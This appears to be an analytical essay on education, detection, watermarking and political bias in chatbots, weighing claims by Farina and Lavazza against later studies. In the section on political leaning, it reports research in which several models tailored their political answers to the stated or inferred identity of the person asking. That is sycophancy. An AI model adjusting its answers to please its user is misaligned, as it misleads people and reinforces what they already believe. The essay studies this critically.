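To show that AI use has weakened a skill, researchers need people who had the skill before they used AI and are worse at it afterwards. Students who never learn to build an argument aren't evidence of this, because they didn't have the skill in the first place.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) comes close to answering this question. The researchers had 354 people work on fraction problems, 191 of them with an AI assistant, then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The people who had used AI did worse on these and skipped more of them than the control group. But the control group had just practised fractions unaided, and people who suddenly lose a helper may not feel like continuing. The experiment shows a short-term fall in performance and effort, which may not last.

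The evidence on professional writing is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. The contrary evidence is an anecdote from Rismanchian, who used ChatGPT for several months to polish the English in his papers. "I realized that I cannot write anymore," he said in FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, and he stopped using it for writing.

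Cunha (2025) argues in *A Perishable Ability?* that whole societies could lose the ability to write, as Greece did when its palace civilisation collapsed around 1200 BCE and the Linear B script fell out of use. The parallel is loose, because the Greeks lost the institutions that needed writing, while people with chatbots still need text. The claim about skill loss has the weakest support of the three.

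### Detectors

Teachers need to know who wrote an essay before they can use it as evidence of a student's writing and thinking. Developers train programs to detect machine-written text, using examples whose origin they know. The program learns which word choices and sentence patterns are more common in machine-written text, and gives each new text a score. A school then investigates essays that score above a threshold it has chosen.

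A detector's accusations are much less trustworthy where cheating is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If ChatGPT wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 90 of them and 9 of the 900 honest essays, so one accusation in eleven is false. If ChatGPT wrote only 10 of the 1,000, the detector flags 9 of them and about 10 honest essays, so more than half of the accusations are false.

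Farina and Lavazza thought users could easily fool detectors by mixing in some human writing. Early experience supported their pessimism. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that caught only 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The company withdrew it that July.

Detectors have since improved. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 evaluation in which a detector called Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, even when other software had altered the AI text to seem human. In their own experiment, Pangram flagged 6.6% of the text from students who were not allowed AI. A week later, when students wrote with no outside resources, it flagged only 0.3% of the same group's text. The drop suggests that the students' natural style explains little of the 6.6%, and that some of them may have used AI despite the ban.

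### Watermarks and the law

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a company adds to text as its model writes. In most places in a sentence, several words would fit. In a simple version, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to label half the vocabulary "green", choosing a different half each time. It then makes the model slightly favour green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green words.

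A person writing 200 words without the key will use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. Suppose a university treats 120 or more as proof of AI use. About 3 in 1,000 human texts will reach that number by chance, and the university will falsely accuse their writers. If the watermark raises the green share to 65%, a machine-written text will average 130 green words, and about 6 in 100 will fall below 120 and go undetected. If students reword half of the text, the average drops to about 115 and roughly three-quarters go undetected.

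Farina and Lavazza predicted that companies would probably have no interest in watermarks, but Google has since developed one, SynthID, which uses a more elaborate method of choosing between words. In a trial on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2024, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

OpenAI's behaviour fits the prediction better. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that the company had held back a working text watermark for about a year. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI also argued that people could defeat the watermark by rewording the text with another model, and that watermarking might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT because English is not their first language.

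The European Union no longer leaves this choice to companies. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched on or after that date, and older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Farina and Lavazza called a legal duty to mark AI-generated text "invasive" and said it would limit everyone's freedom. Their objection seems too strong, since the EU rule leaves people free to generate and publish text. But a watermark can't distinguish a student who had ChatGPT write an essay from a researcher who used it to correct their English, which Farina and Lavazza welcome. The law may also do little for teachers. According to the law firm Cobalt, the mark can be a watermark or metadata, meaning information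 attached to a file. Metadata disappears when a student pastes the words into a new document.

### How universities assess students now

Universities have not settled on one answer. Leitzinger told AFP that students get confused because some classes encourage AI and others ban it.

One introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell has abolished exams and encourages students to use AI in all their work, as its teacher explains in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026). AI may write the code, but students must write reflections in their own voice. Students still get some of the practice that writing provides, but the teacher has to work out whether each reflection is the student's own.

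Other teachers have kept the essay and allowed AI. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) reports on three years of an ethics assignment in introductory computing. The researchers found no significant link between using AI and the quality of the next essay in 2025 or 2026, after adjusting for students' marks on an earlier essay. The 2026 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit, and essay marks don't measure what the students could have written alone.

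In November 2024, the University of Sydney announced that from 2025 students could use AI in assessed work by default, except in supervised exams and tests. This separates two purposes that essays used to serve together. Supervised assessments give teachers the evidence that Farina and Lavazza wanted, while open assessments still depend on students choosing to do the thinking themselves.

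## Does ChatGPT make language and opinions more alike?

Farina and Lavazza (2023) worry about opinions becoming more alike. They argue that ChatGPT has a cultural perspective because of the way OpenAI programmed and restricted it. They say that if very many people use one LLM, its makers' "ideological mainstream" will spread, and the makers will gain the persuasive power that owners of social media platforms already have. They expect governments to want this power too.

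Farina and Lavazza contrast ChatGPT with Wikipedia. A reader who finds a slanted sentence on Wikipedia can report or rewrite it under shared rules, and later readers see the change, whereas ChatGPT's users can't edit its answers for anyone else. Bias in chatbots' answers may also strengthen over time, as people post the text on the web and companies train later models on it.

The argument needs evidence that the model leans one way, that the leaning comes from its makers, and that users adopt it. Farina and Lavazza offer evidence only for the leaning. An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence that users can adopt it. The researchers gave 1,506 people a writing assistant built to favour one side of a debate, and it changed both what people wrote and what they later said they believed.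 But a mild, unintended leaning could have a much smaller effect.

### How far do the models lean?

Farina and Lavazza call ChatGPT "mildly progressive". Citing two 2023 papers by McGee, they say that ChatGPT took no open position on divisive issues such as abortion but tended to express views closer to the Democratic Party's than the Republican Party's. This evidence is limited to an early chatbot and American politics. It also doesn't establish that the leaning was OpenAI's own, since the leaning could also have come from the training text or the people who rated answers.

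Farina and Lavazza's evidence of gender bias comes from BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Kurita and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT strongly preferred male pronouns in contexts related to careers, skills and salaries. Farina and Lavazza infer that hiring software built on BERT could favour men. The finding supports their general claim that models pick up stereotypes from text. But it is weak evidence about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to avoid offensive answers, and a preference for male pronouns does not by itself show that hiring software would favour men.

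Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) provide much better evidence on politics in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They gave three political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One consisted of 1,540 survey questions that Democrats and Republicans had already answered, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of both groups. All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. Their answers were closer to Democrats' on 57–63% of the survey questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

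The researchers then repeated 500 of the more partisan questions and changed only what the person asking said about themselves:

| Person asking | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No stated identity | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The two shifts differ in size partly because the models started near the left end and had little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel also suspect that the models treat an anonymous questionnaire as coming from an academic. When the models were asked which answer the person wanted to hear, 75% of the time they chose the one that Democrats favour, even though nobody had stated an identity.

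This complicates Farina and Lavazza's argument, because a chatbot that adapts to each user is a poor way to spread one outlook and may instead confirm the opinions people already have. That would be a problem too, but it would not make a population's opinions more alike. A chatbot's default political leaning still matters for the many people who never tell it their politics.

Results also depend on the test. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play over several turns and found that seven of eight models leaned left. The eighth, xAI's Grok, leaned slightly right on average, but not significantly. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used a task closer to everyday use. It had models write neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports on political events, then compared the summaries with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. Relative to the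 other models, GPT leaned slightly left and Gemini leaned right.

*The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every model it tested leaned left by default, with little difference between them, and suggests that this is because they learned from similar text. If so, the leaning would come from the web as much as from the company, and "the makers' outlook" is partly the wrong description. People who switched to a competitor would often get much the same politics.

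### English and other languages

The explicit argument about language came two years later, in a chapter of *English in LLMs* (Lavazza, 2025). The university repository lists only Lavazza as its author, but Farina may also have co-written the chapter, since the repository omits Farina and Xiao Yu from the 2024 article on generative AI that they wrote with Lavazza.

The chapter begins with the dominance of English, which was an official language in 67 countries in 2023 and is the common language of science. People who don't speak it lose educational and professional opportunities, a disadvantage the chapter calls "linguistic racism". LLMs are trained mostly on English text, so they may work less well in other languages and bring English-speaking culture into them. Lavazza wants governments and bodies such as UNESCO to protect linguistic pluralism through regulation. One remedy is to build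 small language models for local contexts, with native speakers, anthropologists and sociolinguists helping to choose the data.

In the 2023 article, Farina and Lavazza had welcomed ChatGPT as a way for researchers to get past journals' English-language requirements. Both views can be right, because a Portuguese biologist benefits from publishing in good English even though Portuguese will be used a little less in biology if everyone does the same. Small local models would help only if people chose them over larger ones, and a speaker of a minority language who needs tax advice may reasonably prefer a larger, more capable model.

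AI translation could also help preserve variety. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compared metaphors by native and non-native English writers. The non-native writers' metaphors were more varied as a group, and those of non-native writers who worked in their own language were the most varied. The researchers call the evidence for this second difference directional and not definitive.

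### Do writers become more alike?

People who share a language can also become more alike. Studies of this measure different things that are easy to confuse. Writing styles can become more similar while ideas stay different, and an essay with a rich vocabulary can still resemble other people's.

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, measured how much ideas varied across writers. They asked people to write two short essays, and 247 people produced usable ones. Some wrote without AI, some with either ChatGPT or Claude, and some with both, each in a different role. The assistants gave brief feedback on the text as people wrote.

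The researchers used software to extract each essay's main points and convert them into lists of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers. They then calculated how alike the points were, with 1 meaning identical. Average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. AI improved individual essays' quality scores while the group's ideas became more alike, though even the larger increase, 0.013, is small. The difference between one assistant and two could plausibly be due to chance.

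The metaphor study suggests that people's writing becomes more alike mainly when AI supplies the ideas. When people had their own ideas and used AI only to refine the wording, most of the variety across writers remained.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found larger changes among heavy users. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The 27 who relied on it heavily wrote essays that were similar in meaning, and the share of their essays that took no side was 69% higher than among people without AI. Light users' essays resembled those written without it. But people chose how much to use the chatbot, and someone with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to let it write the essay.

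A second test, by Abdulhai and colleagues, avoids that problem. They had three LLMs revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, using a human expert's comments. The students' own revisions had made small, varied changes to the meaning, but the LLMs made larger changes that all went in a similar direction. This sometimes happened even when the LLMs were told to correct only the grammar. When asked for a general revision, they also cut pronouns by 40–60%, which removed much of the first-person voice. But the students had no chance to reject these edits, as a careful writer would.

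*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports a similar effect in academic abstracts, where LLM rewriting weakened the traces that authors' native languages leave in their English. The researchers call their result an upper bound because one model rewrote every abstract in full, while real authors use AI selectively or not at all.

Kosch and colleagues found no lasting loss of variety in published papers. They analysed all 14,262 papers from the main proceedings of CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. Vocabulary within papers became more varied. One measure of how long a text runs before its words start to repeat rose by 19% between 2021–23 and 2024–26.

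That result is about single texts, so the researchers also measured the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. It was about 0.37–0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose to 0.42–0.45% in 2021–25, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began before ChatGPT existed and disappeared when AI use was probably at its highest. "Delve", a word that many people associate with ChatGPT, became about nine times as common between 2022 and 2024. By 2026 it had returned to its old level, while "underscore" had kept rising.

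The CHI record is good evidence against the claim that everyone's prose is steadily converging. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because the conference grew rapidly, and new authors and topics could have added variety while AI removed some. Shared phrases are also a poor measure of shared ideas, and it was in ideas that Kumar and colleagues found convergence.

Some convergence may be welcome. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that LLMs threaten the variety that collective problem-solving depends on, but accept that a standard language can reduce prejudice against dialects. They also point out that polishing someone's writing with an LLM may erase possible early signs of Alzheimer's disease, such as repetition and missing grammatical words.

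### The feedback loop in numbers

Repeated use could reduce variety. Suppose three writers have styles at 0, 5 and 10 on a scale from plain to ornate, and they share a model whose style is their average, 5. After each round of use, every writer moves 20% of the way towards the model's style, and the company retrains the model on their new average.

After one round the writers are at 1, 5 and 9, so the spread between the outer two has fallen from 10 to 8. After two rounds they are at 1.8, 5 and 8.2, and the spread is 6.4. After t rounds it is

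10 × 0.8ᵗ

which is about 1.1 after ten rounds.

In this example, the loss happens because the writers all copy the model, and retraining only affects where they converge. If the company kept the model fixed at 8, the writers would move to 1.6, 5.6 and 9.6 in the first round, and the spread would again be 8. They would all end up near 8 instead of 5.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, prove this in a more general model. They also add something that the example leaves out, which is that writers have styles they prefer. Each writer moves towards a mixture of their preferred style and the model's. The model's share of the mixture is λ, a number between 0 and 1. In the long run, if everyone has the same λ, the gap between any two writers is their original preferred gap multiplied by

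1 − λ

The three writers above have λ = 1, so they lose all their variety. If λ were 0.5 and they started with their preferred styles, they would settle at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 and keep half their variety.

Personalised models can preserve more. Suppose each writer has their own model, and a share ρ of its new training text comes from that writer and the rest from everyone. The multiplier becomes

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

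With λ and ρ both at 0.5, the outer writers end up 6.7 apart instead of 5. If each model learns only from its own user (ρ = 1), they stay 10 apart. But for any ρ below 1, the gap shrinks towards zero as λ approaches 1, so partly personalised models do little to preserve differences between people who want to sound like the model.

Thejaswi and colleagues also explain why people might conform more than is good for the group. Clear, standard prose benefits its writer, while a distinctive style also benefits other people, whose own writing stands out more when styles differ. Writers have no reason to count that second benefit. Let b be the reward for conforming, θ the value of being distinctive and c the cost of abandoning one's own style. If all writers are alike and b is greater than 2θ, each chooses

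λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

but the group would be best off with

λ = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

With b = 3 and θ = c = 1, writers move two-thirds of the way to the model when half would be best.

These results depend on the simulations' assumptions, and the researchers did not fit the simulations to real writing. People also learn style from colleagues, editors and novels, which the simulations leave out. Personalisation has a political drawback too, since a chatbot that learns to match its user's style might also match their opinions, as the six models did for the conservative Republican.

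### Would several competing models help?

Farina and Lavazza's first remedy for social bias is "the pluralism of LLMs". This would reduce any one company's power over what people read, but it would produce more varied text only if the models differ enough from one another.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that language models are not very different from one another. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported on 25 of the models in detail. On a scale like Kumar and colleagues', answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

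In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison is too easy, because two descriptions of iPhone cases will naturally resemble each other more than either resembles a poem. They looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and 20–32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so sharing a request does not explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected answers from people for comparison.

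Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the study's best-known example with 15 newer models, asking each 50 times for a metaphor about time. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, though many people would probably think of a river too. The other answers included many rarer images, and different prompts made the answers more varied.

One likely reason for the similarity is that companies train on overlapping text and then use RLHF, which Sourati and colleagues say reduces variety in style. People may therefore get less variety from adding another model trained in the same way than from giving their current model a different instruction. Kumar and colleagues' experiment can't separate these two effects, because the writers with two assistants got both a second company's model and a second role.

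### Filters, agreements and open models

Farina and Lavazza also propose tools that detect discriminatory text on the web. These tools could keep openly abusive material out of training data and slow the feedback loop. They would do less about the kind of bias that Kurita and colleagues found, because that bias lies in how often sentences about male engineers occur, and no single one of those sentences is discriminatory.

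Another proposal is that users agree to avoid "tools that have been shown not to be ridden by biases". The "not" must be a slip, since it literally asks people to avoid unbiased tools. Even with the wording corrected, the agreement would be hard to keep. Most tested models show some bias, and Thejaswi and colleagues' analysis suggests why individuals would break the agreement. Each person gets the full benefit of a convenient tool but bears only a small part of the harm its use does to everyone.

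The proposals on transparency and public funding are stronger. Farina and Lavazza want companies to publish at least some of the criteria that guide answers or determine which training sources are chosen. They also ask whether states or international organisations should fund only open LLMs built on transparency and fairness. Lavazza, Farina and Yu returned to transparency and pluralism in the policy proposals of their 2024 article.

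OpenAI and Anthropic have since published some of their criteria for how their models should behave, in OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Readers can criticise these rules and test whether a model follows them, which nobody could do with ChatGPT in 2022. But the companies still write the rules, so the contrast with Wikipedia remains. Publishing the rules doesn't remove a political leaning either, since models from both companies leaned left by default in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests.

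The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train general-purpose models. This requirement began to apply to new models in August 2025. A summary can show which kinds of text a company used, but not how the people who rated answers shaped the model.

The Swiss model Apertus comes closest to what Farina and Lavazza wanted from public institutions. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, about 40% of it not in English, and published the model, its training data and the code. Apertus would make public debate more varied only if many people used it and its answers differed from those of commercial models. Because it is open, outsiders can test for that difference, and speakers of a smaller language can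 retrain it on their own texts instead of building a model from scratch.
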